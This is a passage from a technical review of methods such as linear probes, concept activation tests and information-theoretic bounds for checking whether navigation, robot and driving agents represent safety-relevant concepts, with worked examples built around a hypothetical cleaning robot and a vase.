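Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether the agent's memory contained a map. They trained a decoder, a neural network with many more layers than an ordinary probe, to draw the floor plan near the agent's path from its final memory. They scored it by *intersection over union*, the area that the drawn and true plans share divided by the area that either covers. The average was 32.5%, against 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that followed the same path. Some of the drawing comes from what the decoder learned about houses. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel one, as in a corridor. The decoder could use the same knowledge with the untrained network's memory, so the 20-point gap is a better measure of what the agent remembered than the 32.5% score.

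In another experiment, they gave the memory to a second agent of the same design and trained that agent to use it. It made the same trip with 85% efficiency, 13 points better than with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The memory was just as useful for the trip back. This is good evidence that the map is in a form later layers could use, since a network of the same kind learned to use it.

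However, the agent doesn't remember everything. On many trips it takes a detour in the wrong direction and has to come back, which takes about 100 steps on average. Decoders that tried to recover the agent's past positions made larger errors for these detours than for the rest of the trip. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent remembers what is relevant to reaching its goal. If it had passed something fragile on a detour, it would probably have forgotten that too.

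They also tried to decode maps from agents with a depth camera, and found no conclusive evidence of any. They suggest that a camera allows simpler solutions, so training doesn't force the agent to build a map. An agent that can always look again has less need to remember where the walls are. A tester may therefore find a concept while an object is in view but not after the agent turns away, and an agent with better sensors may have worse memory.

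### Foraging agents

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) applied neuroscience methods to agents that forage for food. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid with food patches, lakes and predators. The agent sees only the squares around it, so it has to remember where food was to survive. Agents without memory soon died.

The researchers could decode from the agent's recurrent memory where it had been and where it would be at least 50 to 100 steps later. They take this as a strong sign of planning, because training included no objective for planning or modelling the world. The agent also seemed to choose its next food patch based on how recently it had visited each one and how much food it had found there.

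It is not surprising that the agent's memory contains its current position, because the researchers added a training objective that required the agent to keep track of it. The future positions are more interesting, but an agent that moves one square at a time between familiar patches is partly predictable from where it is now. A probe that received only the current position and the patches visited so far would show how much of the accuracy comes from planning. It would also be worth probing these agents for predators, since a predator out of view is a danger they can only remember.

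### Robots that encode the instruction and ignore it

Recent robot policies are often *vision-language-action policies*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They typically learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, so results from them may not apply to reinforcement-learning agents.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put several objects in front of a robot and then changed the instruction to name a different object. Across four policies tested in simulation, the robot went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, behaved similarly on a real robot.

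Linear probes of these two policies recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. The policies also still responded to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on one set of tasks fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the target but do not reliably use it to control their actions.

The conclusion about behaviour is solid, but the probes' high accuracy shows only that the network retains the object's name. The probes read the activations at the words of the instruction, which includes that name, so a probe of the raw text would do as well. The result doesn't show whether the network has connected the name with the right object on the table, and one example suggests that it may not have. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the network's attention from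 the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the activations varied mainly with the named object before fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and mainly with the scene afterwards. This makes sense if each training scene nearly always came with the same task, because the robot could then succeed without using the instruction. A warning such as "don't touch the glass" could likewise be easy to decode from the activations but have no effect on what the robot does.

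### Danger and pedestrians in driving policies

Some driving studies probe for danger directly. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained linear probes to detect when a driving policy was about to fail badly. The probes give a risk score to each element that the policy represents, such as another road user or a piece of the map. In its simplest form, their rule for combining n scores is

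risk = log( (1/n) Σ exp(sᵢ) )

An ordinary average would hide a single dangerous car among many harmless ones. If 19 elements score 0 and one scores 5, the average is 0.25, while this formula gives 2.1.

Liang and colleagues found that, across three driving policies, probes predicted failures better than the other monitors they tried and still worked on new routes. If a linear probe can detect an approaching failure in a policy that goes on to fail, the policy evidently encoded some information about the danger but didn't use it enough. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the signal for a nearby car became strong only in the last second before a crash. But a risk probe might also respond to busy junctions, where failures are common, without detecting any particular hazard.

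Other work concerns where and how such information might be stored. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that there are representations from which a linear probe can recover how a quantity, such as the distance to a person, will change under a planned series of movements. Because the proof doesn't guarantee that training produces such a representation, the paper also looks for this structure in a pretrained policy. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies linear probes throughout a network rather than to one component. This is useful because a pedestrian's exact position could be lost between the image encoder and the language model, even if the encoder represented it well. The paper cites an earlier comparison of two designs for the part that connects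 them, neither of which preserved fine spatial detail.

A brief search found no study reporting that a robot or driving policy lacks a named safety concept, such as a person or an obstacle. The nearest result comes from a behavioural test in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which removed the pedestrian from recorded street scenes and compared what six driving policies planned to do with and without the pedestrian in view. It scored the benefit of seeing the pedestrian from −1 to 1. In scenes that called for a reaction, the benefit was between 0.00 and 0.10. Substituting the human driver's recorded path gave 0.57, although that path also differed from the policies' plans for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

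For all six policies, showing the pedestrian changed a safe plan into a collision about as often as it changed a collision into a safe plan. For DiffusionDrive, the first happened five times and the second nine times. Making the scene look like night changed every policy's plans more than removing the pedestrian did. The policies planned from recorded frames and never drove, so they could not correct their plans a moment later.

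Probing the six networks for "pedestrian ahead" on the same scenes would help to show whether the concept is unrepresented or merely unused.

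## What do concept-activation tests add to probes?

A probe can show that a concept is decodable from an agent's activations, but not whether the agent's output depends on it. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures that dependence. It finds the direction in activation space that separates examples of the concept from other examples, then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower an output, such as the score for driving forward. If the test finds no dependence, that may be due to the agent, the vector or the way dependence is measured.

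### The procedure

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) devised the test for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their standard example tests whether a network relies on stripes when it labels a picture "zebra".

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
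2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the classifier's *normal vector*, the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
5. For each picture of a zebra, calculate the derivative of the "zebra" output along v.
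6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
7. Repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The derivative in step 5 is

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

Here z is the list of activations for input x, and h is the part of the network that computes the output from them. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output changes with each activation.

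Step 7 is necessary because a classifier produces a vector even when the "concept" is an arbitrary set of pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the concept vectors' scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures, rather than with a fixed 0.5.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could test independently. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. People who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

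### From zebras to actions

For an agent, the tester has to choose which output to differentiate. In a policy network, the obvious choice is an action's *logit*, the score that the network converts into a probability. In a network trained with DQN, it is the action value. Many agents also estimate the value of the state, which is the expected future reward, and the derivative of that estimate shows whether it falls when a vase is ahead. But a PPO agent needs its value estimate only during training, so a vase could lower the estimate without changing the agent's actions.

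Only the differences between logits affect the policy. If a vase lowers every logit by the same amount, the robot behaves as before. It is safer to measure the concept's effect on the logit for "forward" minus the logit for the best alternative.

To see how the derivative works, suppose the layer has only two activations, and the vector for "vase ahead" is v = (0.6, 0.8). The rest of the network computes the logit for "forward" as

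h = 2 + z₁ − 3 · max(0, z₂ − 1)

and the other logits stay fixed. In one state a vase is ahead, and the activations are (2.2, 2.1). The logit is 2 + 2.2 − 3.3 = 0.9. It rises by 1 for each unit of z₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of z₂, so the gradient is (1, −3) and

S = 1 × 0.6 + (−3) × 0.8 = −1.8

A small step towards "vase ahead" therefore makes driving forward less likely.

In another state, with no vase, the activations are (1, 0.5) and the logit is 3. Because z₂ is below 1, small changes in it don't affect the logit, so the gradient is (1, 0) and S is 0.6. The derivative is now positive, even though a vase discourages this robot from driving forward.

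The result therefore depends on which states the tester includes. Kim and colleagues used pictures of the class, and the closest equivalent for an agent is the set of states in which it drives forward. If the robot avoids vases, hardly any of those states have a vase ahead, so the score would be close to 1 and a tester might conclude that vases attract the robot. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calculates the score over inputs that contain the concept. For the robot, these are the states with a vase ahead, and the score would correctly be close to 0.

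Another remedy is to take a larger step. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) moves the activations a finite distance along the vector and measures how the output changes, which accounts for nonlinearity in the later layers. In the example, a step of length 2 turns the activations of the empty room into those of the room with the vase, and the logit falls from 3 to 0.9. The Sokoban researchers made a similar change when they added a probe's weights to their agent's memory, but they observed the agent's whole route instead of a single output.

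### Two kinds of negative result

If the classifier can't separate the concept examples from the others, it gives no usable vector. The calculation still produces a score, but for an arbitrary direction. The derivatives therefore add no evidence that the concept is missing beyond the failed probe.

If the classifier separates the examples well but the scores look like those of random vectors, the concept is decodable but the output is locally insensitive to it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats classifier accuracy as a test of whether a network encodes a concept, and the derivatives as a test of whether the network uses it for its prediction. A cleaning robot that loses no reward by breaking a vase could well give this result, which would be evidence that the robot does not lack the concept.

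Still, local insensitivity does not show that the agent never uses the concept. A score near 0.5 can also come from large derivatives with opposite signs. For example, a vase ahead might raise the logit for "up" when the square above is free and lower it when a chair stands there. If each happens half the time, the score is 0.5, even though the robot uses the concept every time. Testers should therefore check the sizes of the derivatives as well as their signs.

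A score of 0 is also ambiguous. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the standard score treats a derivative of exactly zero as "not positive", so an output that ignores the concept scores 0, the same as one that the concept always lowers. For the cleaning robot, this would confuse the best case, in which a vase ahead always makes it less inclined to drive forward, with the worst, in which the vase has no effect on its output. Comparing the score with those of random vectors, rather than with a fixed 0.5, exposes the error, because every vector scores 0 when the gradient is zero.

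### Tests on robots and a simulated car

*Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia et al., 2024) adapts TCAV to robots. Its method, BaTCAVe, replaces the single vector with a probability distribution over vectors that could separate the examples. It computes a score for each vector drawn from this distribution and reports the mean and standard deviation. Because robots often output continuous movements instead of choosing from a list, the tester specifies an *action concept*, a condition on the output such as "the gripper moves right and down while open".

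Sagar and colleagues advise against trusting any score when the classifier's accuracy is low. When accuracy is high but the scores vary widely, the concept examples may resemble the comparison examples too closely or the test inputs may be too alike, and the method provides no way to tell which.

| System | How it learned | Concepts tested |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot, a small wheeled robot | Images labelled "obstacle" or "free" | Orange, darkness, distance |
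| Robot arm with position sensors | Imitation | Object, gripper position, gripper orientation, gripper opening |
| Robot arm with camera and instructions | Imitation | Cube, gripper and table; full commands, verbs, gibberish |
| Car in a driving simulator | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Black, green and orange shades; cones |

The JetBot had learned to avoid an orange box. Many of the 20 engineering students the researchers surveyed expected its network to respond to orange, but BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers contrasted dark images with light ones, but orange images with images of random coloured pixels. A direct test gives better evidence. When the researchers changed the brightness of the box, the network's confidence changed too. A robot that avoids dark things may run into a pale one, which is the sort of fault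 safety testers look for.

The arm's results show why the standard deviation matters. For raising the gripper while lifting a cube, the score was 0.98 ± 0.10 for the object and 0.42 ± 0.49 for the gripper's orientation. The second result is almost exactly what we would see if 42% of the sampled vectors scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The test therefore failed to determine the direction of the effect, and 0.42 isn't evidence that the policy ignores orientation. The published table also contains a score of 0.28 ± 0.73, which must be an error because a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

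Only the car learned by reinforcement. Sagar and colleagues examined moments when it steered sharply. The score for black shades, which correlate with the road, rose as the car recovered from pointing off the track. Sagar and colleagues infer that the car recovered by focusing on the road. But green scored almost as high as black, so the scores don't show that the car focused on the road in particular.

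Cones matter more for safety, since a driver has to avoid them. Random images scored nearly twice as high as cones. Sagar and colleagues warn that a distant cone fills only a few pixels, so its signal may be too weak to distinguish the cone images from random ones. Atari probes had the same problem with small objects. A low score for cones is therefore weak evidence that the policy ignores them, and no evidence that its network lacks the concept. A tester could reduce the problem by rendering each scene with and without the cone, so that the two sets of images differ only in the cone.

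Sagar and colleagues also compared two layers of the driving network and found a mean score of 0 at the last convolutional layer and 0.822 at the last fully connected layer. They conclude that the car's errors don't originate in the convolutional layers and that the policy needs more training. The scores alone don't support these conclusions, because a score of 0 could mean either that every derivative was negative or that every derivative was zero.

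### Different layers, different answers

Nicolson and colleagues studied networks trained on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. In every layer they tested, a linear classifier identified shapes with over 93% accuracy. Yet the measured influence of the concept "cross" on the class "solid red squares" was positive in one layer and negative in the next. In a network trained on photographs, classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested, but the measurements showed stripes making "tiger" and "leopard" more likely only in the second-last layer.

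Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers by counting how many layers fell on each side of the score for random vectors. They scaled the result so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means an even split. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for the photographs, and only 2% to 6% of cases were even splits.

They also prove why we shouldn't expect full agreement between layers. A step along a vector in one layer can match a step along a vector in a later layer for every input only if the layers between them are linear, apart from a possible repeating component. The two vectors may represent different aspects of the concept. So if the robot's "forward" output is insensitive to the vase vector in one layer, the tester should repeat the test in the other layers before concluding that the robot doesn't use the concept.

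### Concepts that occur together

A vector trained on vases may represent something that usually accompanies them. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' datasets, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. The network had to recognise striped triangles, and the concept "red" received a high TCAV score. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly, so the researchers think it probably didn't rely on colour. But if only triangles could be red in the test images too, perfect accuracy wouldn't exclude that possibility.

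This problem can hide a missing concept, as with the robot that learned to avoid red rugs because every vase in its training rooms stood on one. A classifier trained on pictures from those rooms would still separate "vase" from "no vase", and its vector would have a strong effect on "forward". Nicolson and colleagues recommend measuring the angle between the vectors of related concepts. If the vectors for "vase" and "red rug" point in almost the same direction, the tester needs pictures of vases without rugs and rugs without vases.

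The comparison examples also affect the vector. Nicolson and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. With random images for comparison, the linear classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy. With images labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but vectors for opposite concepts became unexpectedly similar, perhaps because they shared comparison images. The researchers trust neither set of vectors, even though the scores from both looked plausible and often agreed across layers. The choice of comparison examples may therefore explain a failure to find a vector, and a consistent score doesn't show that the vector represents the right concept.

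### Position in the image

If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the resulting vector represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles only on the left of the image. Vectors for left-hand stripes scored high, while those for right-hand stripes often scored no higher than random vectors.

For the cleaning robot, the concept should include the vase's position. The robot has no reason to stop for a vase to one side, so "forward" could be insensitive to a vector for "vase somewhere in view" even if the robot reliably avoids vases in its path. The tester should train separate vectors for vases to the left, ahead and to the right, and expect the vector for "ahead" to have the largest effect on "forward". Nicolson and colleagues list the AlphaZero chess study among the studies that could have benefited from checking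 whether concepts depended on position or overlapped.

### Noise in the vector

A classifier finds the direction that best separates the examples, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a vase raises activation z₁ and leaves z₂ unchanged, while the lighting raises or lowers both equally. The best classifier subtracts z₂ from z₁ to cancel the lighting, so its vector points along (1, −1). If the gradient of "forward" is (−1, −2), the derivative along that vector, scaled to length 1, is (−1 + 2)/√2 ≈ 0.7. The derivative along (1, 0), the direction in which the vase moves the activations, is −1, so the classifier's vector gives the wrong sign.

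*Navigating Neural Space* found such errors in networks trained on artificial pictures of birds. In one network, noise in the classifier's vector made the sensitivity to wings appear negative when it was positive. The paper's proposed remedy, a *pattern-based* vector, gave the correct sign. A simple way to compute one is to subtract the average activations of the comparison examples from those of the concept examples. In the example above, this would give (1, 0) if both sets had the same average lighting.

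The choice of random examples adds another source of error. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove under mild assumptions that the variance of a concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They found the same in experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this mainly to inputs whose derivative is close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign. Two runs on the same network and concept might therefore give TCAV scores of 0.7 and 0.5.

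Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed supply of random examples among many runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the examples for one vector and changing the score instead. In place of counting signs, their method, α-TCAV, averages

Φ(αS)

over the inputs. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A derivative of zero now counts as ½ instead of 0, so an unresponsive robot no longer gets the same score as a careful one. As α grows, the result approaches the standard score.

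α can be set to 1/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of S caused by uncertainty in the vector. Under a Gaussian model, the result is the probability that the true derivative is positive. If S is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the standard method counts this as 1, while α-TCAV counts it as Φ(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.69. In tests on bird photographs, the standard score varied most between samples, and smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. The two recommendations are compatible, because averaging many runs helps mainly when the score depends only on signs.

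Smoothing can't correct a vector that represents the wrong thing. Some features in the photographs were more common in certain species, and Schnoor and colleagues got noticeably different scores when they balanced the species. A precise score can also reflect a trivial effect. With a hundred times as many examples, τ in the example above would fall to 0.02 and the score would rise to almost 1, although the derivative would still be only 0.1. If a vase lowers the "forward" logit very slightly in every state, the test will almost certainly detect the effect, but the robot will still drive into the vase as long as "forward" has the highest logit.

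## Can a failed probe show that a concept is absent?

A failed probe doesn't show by itself that a concept is absent. Suppose a linear probe for "vase ahead" classifies 51% of its test states correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A tester who concludes that the robot's network has no usable representation of vases assumes that the probe would have detected one in the probed layer, and that if the network had one, it would be in that layer. Either assumption may be false, but testers can check both. Some other kinds of evidence can establish absence without a probe.

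### The best possible probe

Let P be the distribution of a layer's activations in states with a vase ahead, and Q the distribution in states without one. Any yes-or-no probe, however complex, answers "yes" for some set A of activations and "no" for the rest. If the two kinds of state are equally common, its accuracy is

accuracy = ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A))

The largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all possible sets A is the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + TV/2.

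A trained probe uses one particular set A, which may be far from the best one. Its accuracy gives only a lower bound:

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

The right-hand side is the rescaled score that the chess researchers report. For a probe with 51% accuracy it is 0.02, so the true distance could be anything from 0.02 to 1. More test states would give a more precise estimate of the probe's accuracy, but the distance could still be as large as 1.

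Sometimes the states limit how accurate any probe can be. Suppose a chair blocks the camera's view of the square ahead in 70% of states, equally often with and without a vase behind it. The total variation distance (TV) is then at most 0.3, and no probe can exceed 65% accuracy, even if the network represents every visible vase perfectly.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove a similar limit for probes that look for social bias in language models. They measure success by the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. In their opening example, a probe scores 1.0 when every sentence mentions a demographic group, but the same probe on the same model scores 0.70 when about three in ten do. Under their assumptions, even a nonlinear probe can't beat the limit. Testers should therefore count how often the vase is visible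 and compare the probe's score with that ceiling instead of 100%.

### Codes that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can fail completely on the robot that drives along the middle row in both directions. One activation, z₁, represents the robot's heading, and another, z₂, represents the side the vase is on. Each is 1 for right and −1 for left, and the four combinations are equally likely.

| z₁ | z₂ | Vase in front? | Fitted logistic probe | Two-layer probe |
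|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | No | 0.5 | 0 |

This pattern is known as XOR, or "exclusive or". To see why the logistic probe outputs 0.5 everywhere, start with all its weights at zero. For textbook logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the first weight is the average of (p − c)z₁, where p is the probe's output and c is the label. Over the four rows this gives

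¼[(−0.5)(1) + (−0.5)(−1) + (0.5)(1) + (0.5)(−1)] = 0

The slopes for the second weight and the constant are also zero. Because the loss is convex, it is at its minimum where every slope is zero, so training can't improve on 0.5. Some linear rules get three of the four states right, but logistic training doesn't produce them because its loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

A probe with one hidden layer can calculate

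h₁ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, −z₁ − z₂ − 1)

and output h₁ + h₂, which is right in all four states. The total variation distance is 1, although the logistic probe finds nothing.

The robot can use this code too. Suppose its output layer scores "up" as z₁ + z₂, "down" as −z₁ − z₂, and "forward" as a constant 1. The robot then turns up or down whenever the vase is in front and otherwise drives forward, so it avoids every vase. This works even though the output layer is as linear as the failed probe, because choosing the action with the highest score is nonlinear.

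In Pálsson and Björnsson's autoencoder, the linear probe's accuracy for "White has a queen" also fell in the compressed layer, although the network could still reconstruct the queen from that layer. A tester who relied only on the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the network was losing this information. The same thing happened with a simpler concept, whether White's queen was on its starting square, which is one of the 768 inputs. Pálsson and Björnsson sampled a million positions for probing, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. The autoencoder was 99.73% accurate. If that figure counts individual inputs, it means about two errors per position, enough to misplace one piece. But the argument doesn't require perfect reconstruction, because probes could read the queen from the reconstruction.

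*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists other nonlinear codes found in language and sequence models, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers along a spiral, and sequence positions in concentric layers. If a robot stored its compass heading as a point on a circle, a linear probe could read "facing north" but not "facing north or south", because the midpoint between north and south is also the midpoint between east and west. It is unclear how often game-playing or driving agents use such codes. Hammersborg and Strümke, whose 4×5 chess agent represented check only weakly, acknowledge that agents are not guaranteed to represent concepts linearly.

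The obvious check is to train a stronger probe. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) did this with networks that model atoms and molecules. After removing everything about chemical composition that a linear model could predict, it tried to recover the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an r² of about zero, but boosted trees reached 0.68 to 0.95. The paper calls the trees' higher scores inflated and recommends linear probes, which makes sense when the question is what remains linearly accessible. But the result also means that a linear probe can fail completely while most of the information is still there, so its failure alone doesn't show that the information is absent.

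The case for absence is stronger when more powerful probes also fail, as they did in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*. Comparing the agent with an untrained copy can also help. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can read almost any smoothly varying quantity from a wide enough network with random weights. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random units were enough. So if a linear probe succeeds on the untrained copy and fails on the trained agent, as it did for most of the Atari policies, training has made the concept harder for the probe to read, but the information may still be there.

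### The agent's own version of the concept

A probe can also fail because its labels divide states differently from the network. The best-known case is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could read the board accurately from the transformer's activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white.

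The survey reports that linear probes were 62–75% accurate with the old labels and reached 99% with the new ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that accuracy with the new labels rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

The Othello case has the same structure as the XOR example. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so a nonlinear probe can compute the colour from two facts that a linear probe can't combine. The robot's network might likewise represent "vase in front" but not "vase to the north". Testers can relabel their states relative to the agent's position, heading or next action and retrain the probe. They can also examine the states where the probe's error is largest, as the AlphaZero researchers did when they found that the network was predicting captures of the queen.

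If a tester tries enough labels, one will succeed by luck, so the chosen label needs to be tested on new episodes. That label may also describe something other than the safety concept. Suppose a probe fails on "fragile object ahead" but succeeds on "object that will slow me down". The network then represents heavy chairs and vases that jam the robot's wheels, but perhaps not a vase that breaks without delaying it. Finding the agent's version of the concept helps the tester see what is missing.

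### The wrong place, moment or states

A probe may fail because it reads the wrong layer, as with AlphaZero's early blocks, or the wrong moment, as with the robot that turns towards the wall. Testers should probe every layer and any memory, from when the vase comes into view until the robot can no longer avoid it.

Probing each place separately may not be enough. In the XOR example, suppose z₁ is in the current layer and z₂ is in memory. Each activation is 1 equally often with and without a vase in front, so even the best probe of either one alone is right only half the time. A nonlinear probe that reads both is always right.

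Probing many places also makes false positives more likely. In 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but makes researchers more likely to miss a weak signal.

A probe can also fail because the test states are unfamiliar, as may have happened with the chess transformer on Chess960 positions. Kutluozen and colleagues use transfer to a new visual style to test how a network organises information. In their simulation, linear probes of random networks worked well within the range of their training data but failed outside it, unless the networks were very wide.

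If the original probe works on ordinary trips but fails on unfamiliar states, and a new probe trained on some of those states fails on the rest, the network may lack the concept only in unusual rooms. That gap is still serious, because accidents often happen in situations the agent hasn't met before.

Probing for a comparison concept tests several of these explanations at once. The tester could choose an object of similar size that the robot must steer around to collect its reward, such as a small bin, and probe for it with the same number of states. If that probe fails too, the failure to find vases isn't informative. Pálsson and Björnsson describe another check, which is to train a separate model to predict the concept directly from the agent's input. If this model also fails, the labels or the data may be at fault. However, training it may take about as much data as training the agent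 itself.

### How much data a null result needs

When a probe's true accuracy is near 50%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent test states. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, which is 51% throughout the last column of this table.

| Independent test states | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
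|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 59.2% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 54.7% |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | 52.6% |

None of these results differs significantly from guessing, but only the last one rules out an accuracy of 53%. *Equivalence testing*, which is widely used in drug trials, formalizes this distinction. Before the experiment, the tester chooses the largest accuracy that would be too small to matter. The tester can call the probe equivalent to guessing only if the upper limit is below that value.

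If the margin is too high, the test can miss a real representation. For example, if the robot can see the square ahead in only 5% of states, a perfect representation of visible vases gives a probe accuracy of 52.5%. With a margin of 53%, the test would wrongly suggest that the robot doesn't represent vases. The test also puts an upper bound on just the trained probe's accuracy, so the robot could still represent vases in a form that this probe can't decode.

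Successive states from one trip are not independent. If m states come from each trip and the correlation between the probe's successes on them is ρ, the effective number of states is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 2,500 states from 50 trips and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 2,500/25.5 ≈ 98, so the interval is back to about ±10 points. Splitting the same data again doesn't help either. When Hai and Li treated five re-splits of one sample as independent, their test gave a false positive in 22–37% of experiments on pure noise, instead of the intended 5%.

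They also calculate how many test states a probe needs to detect a weak signal:

n ≈ (2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (sα))²

Here α is the share of examples that carry evidence of the concept, and s is the distance between the two groups of activations, measured in standard deviations. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. If s is 1 and one state in ten carries evidence, the tester needs about 2,600 states. If only one in twenty does, the tester needs four times as many. When a test uses fewer states than it needs, Hai and Li recommend calling the result "underpowered" rather than the model "unbiased".

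The probe also needs enough states to learn from. Testers can train it on a quarter, a half and all of their data. If its accuracy is still rising, they don't yet have a null result.

Neuroscientists have debated the same issue. In some memory experiments, people held two items in mind but attended to only one. Decoders failed to find the unattended item in electrical recordings from the scalp until after a brief flash on the screen. Some researchers inferred that the brain had stored the item in the connections between neurons instead of in their ongoing activity. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte reanalysed such recordings in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories* (2021). They decoded the item without the flash and attributed the original failure to weak statistical power.

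A probe can also fail because the recording method lost the information. *Single-unit recordings in the macaque face patch system reveal limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared brain scans of monkeys with recordings from individual neurons. In some face-processing areas, the neurons strongly represented whose face the monkey saw, but decoders couldn't recover this from the scans. This is less of a concern for artificial networks, because researchers can record every activation exactly. But if they average a layer's activations over the whole image to save space, they may lose the vase's position.

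### Do networks lose information?

Information theory gives a strict definition of absence. The *mutual information* between a concept T and activations R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the concept in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A balanced yes-or-no concept has an uncertainty of one bit. According to the *data processing inequality*, applying a function g to the activations can't add information:

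I(T; g(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

A network's layers are functions applied one after another, so information about the vase can only stay the same or decrease. It stays the same if different observations always produce different activations, because we could then, in principle, work out the observation from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses this argument to show that the language network BERT contains exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

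The paper therefore recommends using the most accurate probe available, since every probe gives a lower bound on the information and a better probe gives a tighter one. The bound can still be loose. In six of eleven languages in the paper's experiments, probes extracted less information about parts of speech from BERT than from a fixed list of numbers for each word. If BERT's activations identify the word, as the paper assumes, they contain at least as much information as those numbers. The probes must therefore have missed some of it, even though the researchers trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best.

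Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the assumption holds for a common kind of language model. If the network starts from random weights and its operations are smooth, two different texts have zero probability of producing identical final activations, both before and after training by gradient descent. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no identical activations. They also reconstructed the exact input text from the activations at a given layer.

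The proof doesn't cover many game-playing and robot agents, because their networks often use max(0, x), which turns every negative number into zero. If an activation would be −0.4 without a vase and −0.1 with one, both become 0, and the difference is lost unless another activation preserves it. Rounding numbers to save memory can also erase such differences.

Even where information survives, this definition of absence is too strict to be useful. A vase might change a single activation by one part in a million. The mutual information would still be a full bit, even if the robot's later layers never responded to so small a difference.

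### Usable information

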